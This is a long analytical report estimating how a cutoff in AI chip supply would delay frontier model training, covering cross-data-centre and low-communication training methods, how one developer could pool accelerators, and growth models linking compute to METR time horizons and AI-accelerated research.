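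Universities would be safest with machines they already owned. For more computing power, they would depend on public money. CNAS estimates that private companies are investing roughly $23,000 in AI this year for every dollar Congress has given the National AI Research Resource. Raising that budget after a shock would mostly move chips from one American user to another. A government that wants its researchers to have computing power in a crisis would do better to buy machines, or reserve time on them for several years, while factories are still making more.

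## Engineering evidence on joining existing accelerators into larger training clusters

A company with a tenth of the world's accelerators could still be unable to train one model on most of them, because they are spread across dozens of data centres and many are serving customers. If few new chips arrived, a developer that wanted a bigger training run could reassign chips from serving customers, ship servers to a larger site, or train one model at several sites over long-distance links. Companies already want such links because clusters of 100,000 or more accelerators are outgrowing single data centres, as Shilov (2026) describes in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*.

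### Why scattered chips are worth less than their sum

Companies usually train large models with data parallelism, in which each of many groups of accelerators holds a full copy of the model. Each group processes its own share of a batch of text and calculates how the model's parameters, its adjustable numbers, should change. The groups then average these changes, called gradients, update their copies and start the next batch. Training can take hundreds of thousands of these steps, and no group can start a new one until the averaging finishes.

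Chips within a group exchange data far more often than chips in different groups, so they have to be close together. A site that keeps its own copy of the model therefore needs a fairly large cluster. *Expert parallelism at hero scale* (Wojdyla, 2026) describes a 535-billion-parameter model that takes up almost 8 terabytes of memory during training. Just holding it would take at least 44 Nvidia B200s.

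Mixing generations of chips wastes capacity too. Suppose a cluster has equal numbers of H100s and B200s, the B200s are 2.5 times as fast, and every chip gets the same amount of work. The B200s would be idle most of the time, and the cluster would deliver only 57% of its rated speed. Engineers can avoid much of this waste by giving faster chips more data, but the chips also differ in memory, so each type may need its own setup.

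Faults waste more computing time as a cluster grows, because one failed chip can stop all the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) simulated clusters in which each chip failed once a year on average. With 1.2 million chips, one would fail every 26 seconds. A conventional system that could continue without the failed section did useful work 58% of the time. Splitting the cluster into eight groups that didn't wait for one another raised this to 88%.

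The simulated failure rate is high. Meta's Llama 3 run had about 0.17 unexpected interruptions per GPU a year, so it would take around 7 million such GPUs to match the simulated rate. The simulation's smallest cluster fails about as often as 870,000 of them would. In that cluster, conventional training lost 12% of its time and the eight groups lost 2%. But the simulation assumes that recovery takes tens of seconds, whereas Meta's restarts have taken up to 10 minutes.

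### A worked communication example

Suppose two sites train the 535-billion-parameter model together, and each step takes five seconds of computing. If the sites send gradients as 16-bit numbers, each has to send the other:

*535 billion × 16 bits = 8.56 trillion bits*

The table shows how long each exchange takes over three kinds of link, and how much longer training takes if the chips sit idle during it.

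| Link | Speed | Time per exchange | Training time, exchanging every step | Training time, exchanging every 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business internet connection | 10 gigabits per second | 14 minutes | 172 times as long | 2.7 times |
| One dedicated line | 800 gigabits per second | 10.7 seconds | 3.1 times | 1.02 times |
| Purpose-built fibre network | 136 terabits per second | 0.06 seconds | 1.01 times | No visible change |

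The two faster links are existing networks. One is the dedicated line that the South Korean telecoms company KT offers between AI data centres, described in IEEE ComSoc's *KT’s 800 Gbps “AI-Dedicated Lines” for AI Data-Center Interconnects*. The other is the fibre network that WhiteFiber built to join two data centres 83 km apart. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that this network runs over 12 strands of fibre and went on sale to customers in October. The figure for its speed comes from WEKA's *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026), a promotional page by one of WhiteFiber's suppliers, which also gives a round-trip delay of 0.9 milliseconds.

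Separate sites can train together almost as if they were one when they have a very fast link or rarely exchange data. They can also hide part of the delay from sending data by transmitting some gradients while they calculate others.

Wojdyla's model is a mixture of experts, which uses only about 23 billion of its 535 billion parameters for any one word fragment. This reduces computing but not communication, since the sites still have to exchange updates for all the parameters.

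### Data centres that already train together

The largest documented case is at Meta. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) describes training jobs on more than 100,000 GPUs in several buildings, beginning with Llama 4. The links between buildings can carry only a third to an eighth of what the machines could send at full speed. This is enough because Meta keeps the most frequent communication within one part of a building, so only 11.3% of the traffic crosses between buildings.

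Meta's researchers then tested worse links, using racks of H100s and spools of fibre up to 500 km long. They compared data parallelism between buildings with pipeline parallelism, in which each building holds different layers of the model and passes its results to the next. When the links could carry only a sixteenth of full traffic, data parallelism was 28% faster for an ordinary model with 17 billion parameters. For a 40-billion-parameter model with 128 experts, pipeline parallelism was 49% faster. A developer that joined unfamiliar sites in a hurry could easily lose more speed from a poor layout than from the distance.

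Google and Microsoft also train across sites. Lockwood's *multicluster training* describes how Google trained the first Gemini model at several sites, with one copy of the model on each group of 4,096 TPUs. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a dedicated network that joins its new Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta to older AI supercomputers. According to Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, the network has 120,000 miles of fibre, some of it new and some bought years ago for other purposes. The chip analyst Dylan Patel, quoted in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, says Microsoft has signed fibre deals worth more than $10 billion. None of these sources includes an estimate of how much efficiency the companies lose by training across sites.

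Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* estimates the slowdown in a much larger, hypothetical run, which would train a 72-trillion-parameter model on about 10 million H100e at 23 sites connected by a 4,800 km ring of fibre. With links of 6,000 terabits per second, exchanging data between sites would take about 0.22 seconds of each five-second step and lengthen training by less than 5%. The network would cost around $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

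The 5% figure is probably optimistic for sites that were not designed to work together. Epoch AI assumes that data travels around the ring only once per step, but in one of Meta's simulations, each step needed 62 separate exchanges among groups of 1,024 GPUs. A delay of one millisecond, roughly the time light takes to travel 200 km through fibre, slowed training sharply. Li and colleagues found that links between regions lost data more than 20 times as often as links within a building.

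### Training with fewer exchanges

Sites without such fast links could use DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), a method that Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023. Each site trains its own copy of the model for, say, 100 steps. The sites then average the changes to their copies, use the average to update the shared model, and begin again. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that sites could go up to 500 steps between exchanges with a small loss of quality.

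The loss arises because the copies drift apart between exchanges. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) identifies merging the copies as the method's weak point. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) measured the effect on a small language model using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). With two machines, perplexity rose from 34.1 to 35.4 when they exchanged every 128 steps, and to 36.4 when they exchanged every 512. With four machines, exchanging every 128 steps gave slightly better results than exchanging every step, so differences of this size may be partly chance.

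Training seems to become less efficient as it is spread across more sites. Epoch AI calculates from earlier experiments that going from one site to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the training compute. If the trend continued, a run at 23 sites would need about 1.8 times as much compute as a single-site run to reach the same quality.

Douillard and colleagues found no such penalty with Decoupled DiLoCo. In this method, each group of chips sends a piece of its model to a central coordinator at every step and keeps training while the coordinator merges whatever pieces have arrived. With eight groups, models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters matched the benchmark scores of conventionally trained ones. But average scores might not reveal a modest loss of efficiency. The penalty may also shrink as models grow, which Douillard and colleagues say happened in their experiments.

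The same paper has the best evidence on mixing hardware. Four groups of chips used one generation of TPU and four used another. The slowest group was 18% slower than the fastest, before the researchers added further variation. When the coordinator waited for every group, the chips were busy 84% of the time. When it waited for only one, the chips were always busy, but the average score on image tasks fell from 37.6 to 25.7. Adding a short grace period for slower groups kept the chips always busy and raised the score to 37.0. The experiment didn't combine TPUs with Nvidia or Amazon chips, which need different software.

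Google DeepMind (2026) has also used DiLoCo to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over links of only 2–5 gigabits per second. But Meta's largest Llama 4 model has 2 trillion parameters, about 170 times as many. A frontier developer that relied on DiLoCo would be using it at a scale far beyond the published evidence.

Training over the public internet is further behind. By the end of 2025, the largest such runs had taken about a thousandth of the computing used to train the biggest models. One of them, the 10-billion-parameter INTELLECT-1, alternated 38 minutes of training with seven minutes of exchanging data. Epoch AI thinks a shortage of chips will hold these projects back more than slow connections will. Their small size is therefore weak evidence of what a company with dozens of large data centres could do. To reduce waiting time, *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026)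 replaces exact agreement among all the sites with approximate agreement, and reports large gains in chip utilisation.

### Work that tolerates distance

Much of building a modern model doesn't need tightly connected chips. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds more likely. The attempts, called rollouts, are independent, so they can run anywhere that has a recent copy of the model. Developers often use copies that are two to five updates old, which gives them time to send out new ones.

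The start-up Prime Intellect did this in 2025 with INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model. More than 800 machines generated rollouts over the internet, which took four times as much computing as updating the model. At the same ratio, a developer with one million H100e at a single site could use another four million scattered elsewhere. Sending the 535-billion-parameter model to a rollout site at 16-bit precision would take 14 minutes over the business connection in the table, and the text sent back would be much smaller.

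Generating synthetic training data and answering customers' requests are also easy to spread across sites. Pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of learning from text, is the hardest to spread because every step depends on results from all the chips. If chip supplies were cut off, a developer would do best to reserve its best-connected sites for pretraining and move everything else to smaller ones.

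### Taking chips from customers

Switching a chip from serving to training does not require moving it, but it reduces revenue. Anthropic's annualized revenue was $30 billion at the end of March 2026, according to Epoch AI. If Anthropic had halved its service for 100 days and lost revenue in proportion, it would have lost about $4 billion, and it might also have lost customers permanently.

Using only idle chips would be much cheaper. Demand varies over the day, and *Google Explores Distributed AI Training* (Miller, 2026) describes Google's interest in training on spare capacity across its data centres. Douillard and colleagues simulated this with a 2-billion-parameter model by adding groups of chips from time to time. When the added groups doubled the available computing for half the work, Decoupled DiLoCo finished in 75% of the normal time. Conventional training took 102%, because bringing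 in the new chips used up all the time they saved.

The 75% figure is exactly what would result if extra chips joined and left without any overhead, so real savings would probably be smaller. A shortage would also leave fewer idle chips to borrow, since companies would try to sell every hour of computing they had.

### Moving the servers

Shipping servers to one site would remove the need for long-distance links, but the site would need enough power and cooling. Microsoft's Blackwell racks draw about 140 kW each and need building-wide liquid cooling. Blackwell chips totaling one million H100e would fill about 5,600 of these racks and draw 780 MW, excluding cooling. A new grid connection of that size would come too late, because requests for more than 200 MW take over 55 months in the United States.

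A cutoff would ease this problem in one way, because data centres under construction when deliveries stopped would have power and cooling for chips that never arrived. Operators could move newer racks into these buildings fairly easily, but many H100 servers are air-cooled and might not suit the buildings.

CoreWeave takes a few weeks to three months to install new hardware, which is the nearest guide to how long moving existing servers would take. A server out of use for two months would lose 17% of a year's work. That is more than the 5% loss Epoch AI gives for sites with excellent links, so moving makes most sense for chips at small or poorly connected sites.

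Long-distance links need scarce equipment too. Epoch AI's 23-site network would use about 5,500 high-end switches, whose chips also come from TSMC, along with lasers that were already in tight supply in 2026. Companies could take some of this equipment from data halls still waiting for accelerators. Laying new fibre between states would require many permits, so a developer that already had a network like Microsoft's would have a large head start.

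### The largest pool one developer could gather

Pooling chips is worthwhile only if the pool can do more than the largest single site, and single sites are already powerful. Lee (2025) calculates in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Atlanta site could complete 23 such runs a month. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 has since reached a computing capacity equivalent to 1.475 million H100s.

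As a rough estimate, one developer could gather 4 million H100e for a single training run through voluntary deals, or 10 million if the US government ordered other companies to help. The table starts from the 42 million H100e likely to be running at the end of 2026. It assumes that half of the chips a developer controls go into the run, and the rest serve customers and support smaller experiments.

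| How the developer gets the chips | H100e it controls | H100e in one run | Equivalent at a single site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary deals | 8 million | 4 million | 2.2–3.8 million |
| Merger of two leading labs | 14 million | 7 million | 3.5–6.7 million |
| US government direction | 20 million | 10 million | 4.7–9.5 million |

The first row adds one million H100e to the 7 million that OpenAI could be using by then, which would take about three deals the size of Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1. The second row assumes that OpenAI merges with Anthropic, since outside forecasts give the two companies similar data centre capacity at the end of 2026. The third row gives one developer about two-thirds of the roughly 31 million H100e in the United States.

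The large AI sites that Epoch AI tracks average about 200,000 H100e, so the three runs would need roughly 20, 35 and 50 sites. The figures in the last column depend on how well those sites work together. The lower figures apply DiLoCo's penalty for additional sites, extrapolated well beyond the eight in the experiments. The higher figures assume that fast fibre connects every site and that exchanges between sites add only 5% to training time. Neither set includes time lost to faults.

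Voluntary deals would be the quickest to arrange, but they would be expensive. OpenAI paid roughly $18,000 per H100e for a year of cloud computing in 2025. At that rate, renting 4 million H100e for 100 days would cost about $20 billion, and a cutoff could multiply rents. A merger would need approval from competition regulators. A government order could override leases, but engineers would still have to make Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips work together on the same model.

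Pretraining might not be able to use the largest pools efficiently. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, an older analysis, puts the limit for a three-month run at 2 × 10²⁸ operations, or about 4.3 million H100e running at 30% of their rated speed. Beyond that, moving data takes longer than the calculations. Epoch AI's 23-site plan is larger, but it relies on batches of 1.1 billion word fragments. DeepSeek used at most 63 million for its V3 model, and increasing the batch size eventually stops improving a model. A developer with 10 million H100e might therefore get more from them by pretraining on fewer than half and using the rest for rollouts.

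## Growth models: how much a shock would delay frontier training

A developer could join scattered accelerators for one unusually large training run, but any further increase would have to come from new chips or better methods. A shock could therefore delay a training run of a given size and an AI model of a given ability by different amounts of time.

The delay to a training run of a given size can mostly be calculated from how fast compute grows. At the recent rate of four- to fivefold a year, a run ten times as large as today's would arrive in about 18 months. If a developer's compute stopped growing for a year and then returned to its old growth rate, that run would come a year late. The developer could train for longer instead, but doing ten times the work on the same chips would extend a three-month run to two and a half years.

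A shock usually delays a given AI ability by less than it delays a training run of a given size, because training methods improve in the meantime and let a developer get the same result with less computing. How much less depends on whether those improvements also need new chips.

### How the compute-slowdown model works

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how slower growth in compute would delay AI abilities. It measures ability by time horizon, a metric from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that a model should complete at a given success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon at 50% reliability has a roughly even chance of completing a task that takes an expert two hours. The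 tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

The model has four steps:

1. A model's time horizon depends on its effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A method that halves the computing needed for a given result doubles the efficiency.
2. Researchers improve efficiency by running experiments, and experiments need compute as well.
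3. If experimental compute grows at a steady rate for long enough, efficiency settles into steady growth at a proportional rate.
4. If training and experimental compute grow together, effective compute grows in proportion to a developer's total research compute.

The second step is the important one for a chip shock. In symbols, with *A* for efficiency and *E* for experimental compute:

*rate of improvement in A ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ*

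Here λ sets how much running more experiments helps, and β sets how much harder it becomes to find new ideas as methods improve. In steady growth, efficiency grows λ/β times as fast as experimental compute.

Whitfill and colleagues then turn to the historical record. Time horizons and OpenAI's research compute both grew at steady exponential rates up to 2025. If the four steps are right, both can do so only if each doubling of effective compute multiplies the time horizon by the same factor. This gives the main result:

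*growth rate of time horizon = constant × growth rate of research compute*

Both growth rates are measured on a logarithmic scale, so fourfold annual growth is twice as fast as twofold growth. If a developer's compute doubled each year instead of quadrupling, its models' time horizon would take twice as long to double.

### The test on Llama and Qwen

Under the model, time horizon plotted against training compute should form a straight line on logarithmic axes if the training method is fixed. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, because each family includes models of several sizes trained by nearly the same method. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, somewhat less carefully than METR normally does, and estimated other time horizons from benchmark scores.

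A single slope accounted for 91% of the variation within the groups compared. Part of the remaining error probably arose because Meta trained small and large Llama models on the same text, which isn't the most efficient use of compute at every size. Correcting for this raised the figure to 95%. The slope implies that ten times the training compute multiplies the time horizon by about 2.8.

The fit is good, but it comes from only two model families, and the line flattens slightly at the top. It also tests only the first step of the growth model. Comparing AI models that share a training method can't show whether finding a better method requires more compute, which matters most in a chip cutoff.

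### The projected delays

The paper forecasts time horizons using OpenAI's spending projections, which The Information reported in September 2025. Under those projections, OpenAI's compute would grow at about its historical rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Whitfill and colleagues assume that computing per dollar keeps improving as it did from 2018 to 2025.

With the slower growth in compute, AI models would complete one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability, the same milestone would be delayed by seven years. The delay is longer at higher reliability because models would reach it later, so more of the progress towards it would happen during the slow period. One-week tasks at 50% reliability would be delayed by only two years.

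These delays could be underestimates. The flattening in the researchers' data suggests that the benefit of extra training compute may decline as models grow. When they included such a decline, the delay for one-week tasks rose from two years to seven.

### The seven-month doubling time is out of date

The projections start from METR's finding that time horizons doubled every seven months between 2019 and 2025. METR revised its estimates in early 2026 using more long tasks, and time horizons now appear to have grown about tenfold a year since 2024, doubling every 3.6 months.

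The growth rate of METR's time horizons is easier to measure than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%. A systematic error in the completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

A steady doubling time can also hide the fact that some doublings are harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some past growth came from crossing the easier range, so projecting it forward may overestimate how fast longer horizons will grow.

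When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, also describes abilities relevant to AI research as getting harder to measure. If the best models had reached 16 hours by May, one-month tasks of about 167 working hours were 3.4 doublings away. Models would reach that length in mid-2027 on the faster trend and mid-2028 on the slower one, so the paper's dates are already too late for a world without a shock.

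Time horizons started growing faster in 2024 but the world's computing capacity didn't, so the model's assumption of proportional growth can't explain the acceleration by itself. Labs may have moved more of their compute into reinforcement learning, which would speed up progress only until reinforcement learning took up a large share of the total. Or something other than compute may have begun to matter more.

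### From a slowdown to a cutoff

Suppose a shock cut a developer's logarithmic compute growth to a quarter of its usual rate, for example from 4.5-fold a year to about 1.5-fold. By the proportional rule, a seven-month doubling time would lengthen to 28 months, and a 3.6-month doubling time to about 14.

The table applies the rule to different losses of supply. It assumes that 3% of chips fail each year and that a developer's compute grows at the same rate as the world's stock, which would normally grow 2.6-fold in 2027.

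| New supply in the year after the shock | Growth in stock | Share of normal logarithmic growth | 7-month doubling becomes | 3.6-month doubling becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As expected | 2.6-fold | 100% | 7 months | 3.6 months |
| 30% below expected | 2.1-fold | 78% | 9 months | 4.6 months |
| 80% below expected | 1.3-fold | 27% | 26 months | 13 months |
| A tenth of the end-2026 pace | 1.05-fold | 5% | 11 years | 5.6 years |

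The proportional rule is unreliable for the last row. Whitfill and colleagues modelled slower growth in spending, with a developer still getting more compute every year, and their formula gives the long-run growth rate. They say that algorithmic progress adjusts within months while compute is growing quickly, but the adjustment takes longer when growth slows. If compute stopped growing altogether, the proportional rule would imply no algorithmic progress, but the equation behind it would still allow some, because researchers could keep running experiments on the chips they had.

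How fast they would progress depends on β. If β is 1, a fixed amount of experimental compute adds the same absolute amount to efficiency each year. The paper estimates that efficiency has been growing about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval of roughly twofold to 37-fold. Starting from the central estimate, efficiency would be 2.3 times its original level after one year of frozen compute and 3.5 times after two years, compared with 3.5 times and 12 times without a shock.

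The effect of a one-year freeze is then fairly easy to bound, provided compute growth afterwards returns to its old rate:

- If algorithmic progress doesn't depend on new compute, a given level of ability comes about six and a half months late, because only the growth in training compute is missing.
- If algorithmic progress depends entirely on experimental compute, ability is about eight and a half months behind when the freeze ends. The delay then approaches a full year, as the missing experiments hold back later improvements.

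The dispute matters much more in a longer freeze. The next table shows how long a developer would take to raise its effective compute tenfold, which would multiply its models' time horizon by about 2.8. The rows with research labour use the assumption in the paper's appendix that labour contributes 67% of the input to algorithmic progress and experimental compute 33%.

| Assumption | Time to ten times the effective compute |
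|---|---|
| No shock | 10 months |
| Frozen compute, efficiency still grows 3.5-fold a year | 22 months |
| Frozen compute, research labour grows threefold a year | 2.6 years |
| Frozen compute, research labour grows 1.6-fold a year, as OpenAI's staff has | 3.8 years |
| Frozen compute, experiments are the only input | 7 years |

A developer could shorten all of these times by pooling chips or diverting them from customers, but each step would help only once.

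### Whether algorithmic progress needs more compute

Whitfill and colleagues treat compute as the only limit on algorithmic progress. This assumption excludes a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without needing more chips. They acknowledge this and say their model holds only until such a process begins. Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI already does enough research work to make the exclusion a serious problem.

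The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks examining internal performance data, training compute, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

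The size of the acceleration is less certain. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when other companies' models were included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

Anthropic's programming records also support this. Its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, uses a standard economic model to estimate the effect on research. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps only with coding, the model implies that each now accomplishes √8, or about 2.8, times as much. The result is similar whether coding and other work are fairly good or fairly poor substitutes. Kwa settles on a lower estimate of about 2.5 times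 because AI may write longer code for the same job, or code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand.

More productive researchers don't speed up research by the same factor, because they still have to wait for experiments. Kwa uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

*research speed ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45*

By this formula, if researchers accomplish 2.8 times as much, the overall speed rises by a factor of only 1.8. That is consistent with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI had not come close to doubling the company's pace of progress.

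Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses the same formula to challenge METR's 80% figure. A company whose researchers can test more ideas has good reason to give them more chips. Counting that extra research compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. A company can greatly expand its experiments without making its final training runs grow any faster, so METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle this.

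AI researchers also run on chips, so more compute means both more AI researchers and more experiments running in parallel (Parrack 2026, *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*). By Greenblatt's formula, a year-long cutoff that left a developer with 37% of the compute it expected would slow its research to 64% of normal speed if research labour were unaffected. If AI did all the research and the number of AI researchers fell in proportion to compute, the speed would drop to 37%. More efficient models could offset some of this loss by doing more work on each chip.

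Research labour could make up for frozen compute only if it grew much faster. Kwa puts the growth in compute at threefold a year, which by Greenblatt's formula multiplies research speed by about 1.6 annually. If compute stopped growing, research labour would need to grow by an additional factor of 2.5 each year to have the same effect.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns. But METR was studying a company whose compute was growing rapidly, so its finding is weak evidence about what would happen if the growth stopped. A cutoff would probably slow algorithmic progress without ending it. The 22-month row in the table looks too optimistic because it leaves out the role of experiments, and the seven-year row looks too pessimistic because it leaves out the role of researchers. The rows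 between them, at roughly two and a half to four years, are easier to defend.

### A simulation built on AI 2027

Few forecasts combine a loss of Taiwan with a model of AI progress. One amateur simulation from 2025 does so by modifying *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It describes a race between two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. In the simulation, an attack on Taiwan cuts American companies' supply of new chips by a factor of 12 to 18.

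The simulation mainly asks when DeepCent would catch up. In one version, progress is proportional to the total computing each company has done since May 2025. The answer depends heavily on whether the US government makes American labs merge, which would multiply OpenBrain's compute by 2.5:

- After an attack in November 2026, the companies draw level 41 months from the start if American labs merge, but after 33 months if they don't.
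- After an attack in March 2026, they draw level after 37 months even with a merger.

In another version, progress depends on the square root of compute, so a large stock of chips helps less. The result then depends on whether China steals one of OpenBrain's advanced models in January 2027. If it does, the simulation gives DeepCent all of OpenBrain's progress up to that point. The remaining American lead is eight months if the attack comes in November and three months if it comes in March. Without the theft, the United States stays ahead.

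Both attack dates have passed, and the simulation's assumptions about recovery were optimistic. In it, American chip supply resumes growing 3.4-fold a year immediately after the attack, so even an 18-fold cut would be made up in less than two and a half years. The simulation is more useful for showing how much a merger or a theft could matter than for estimating how long a cutoff would delay AI.

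Professional forecasters have mostly not addressed the question. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* notes that even the AI Futures Project doesn't mention a conflict over Taiwan in its overall forecasts. The essay accepts that a model can reasonably omit such shocks, but asks forecasters to say when they omit them, estimate how likely the shocks are, and make separate forecasts for a war scenario.

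### An earlier shortage and a six-week delay

Past interruptions to the compute supply provide little evidence of how much a shock would delay frontier training. Some observers have suggested that the chip shortage of 2020–2022 slowed the growth of frontier training. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's research compute grew at a roughly constant rate from 2018 to 2025, which is evidence against a lasting slowdown. But a slowdown of a few months could easily fail to show up in the annual spending figures behind that estimate. AI companies could also outbid other chip buyers more easily then than now.

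Delaying a training run can delay dangerous capabilities by much less. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the AI Futures Project's model gives a median delay to dangerous capabilities of two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic keeps all its chips and continues its other research during the delay. But in a supply shock, every developer would receive fewer chips than expected, which would hinder experiments as well as pretraining.

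The same group's proposal to limit research compute, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), is a closer comparison. From January 2027, it would let companies devote at most 15% of their compute to making their models more capable, down from 64% at the paper's example company. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that this would delay an intelligence explosion, a period of rapid AI self-improvement, by a year. So even forecasters who expect AI to automate its own development think that cutting compute would slow that development considerably.

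The cap would remove about three-quarters of the example company's capabilities research compute. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) expect such a cap to slow progress immediately. A cutoff would take effect more gradually. After a year, it would leave the world's stock 63% below trend, still a smaller reduction than the cap would impose on the company's research from the first day.
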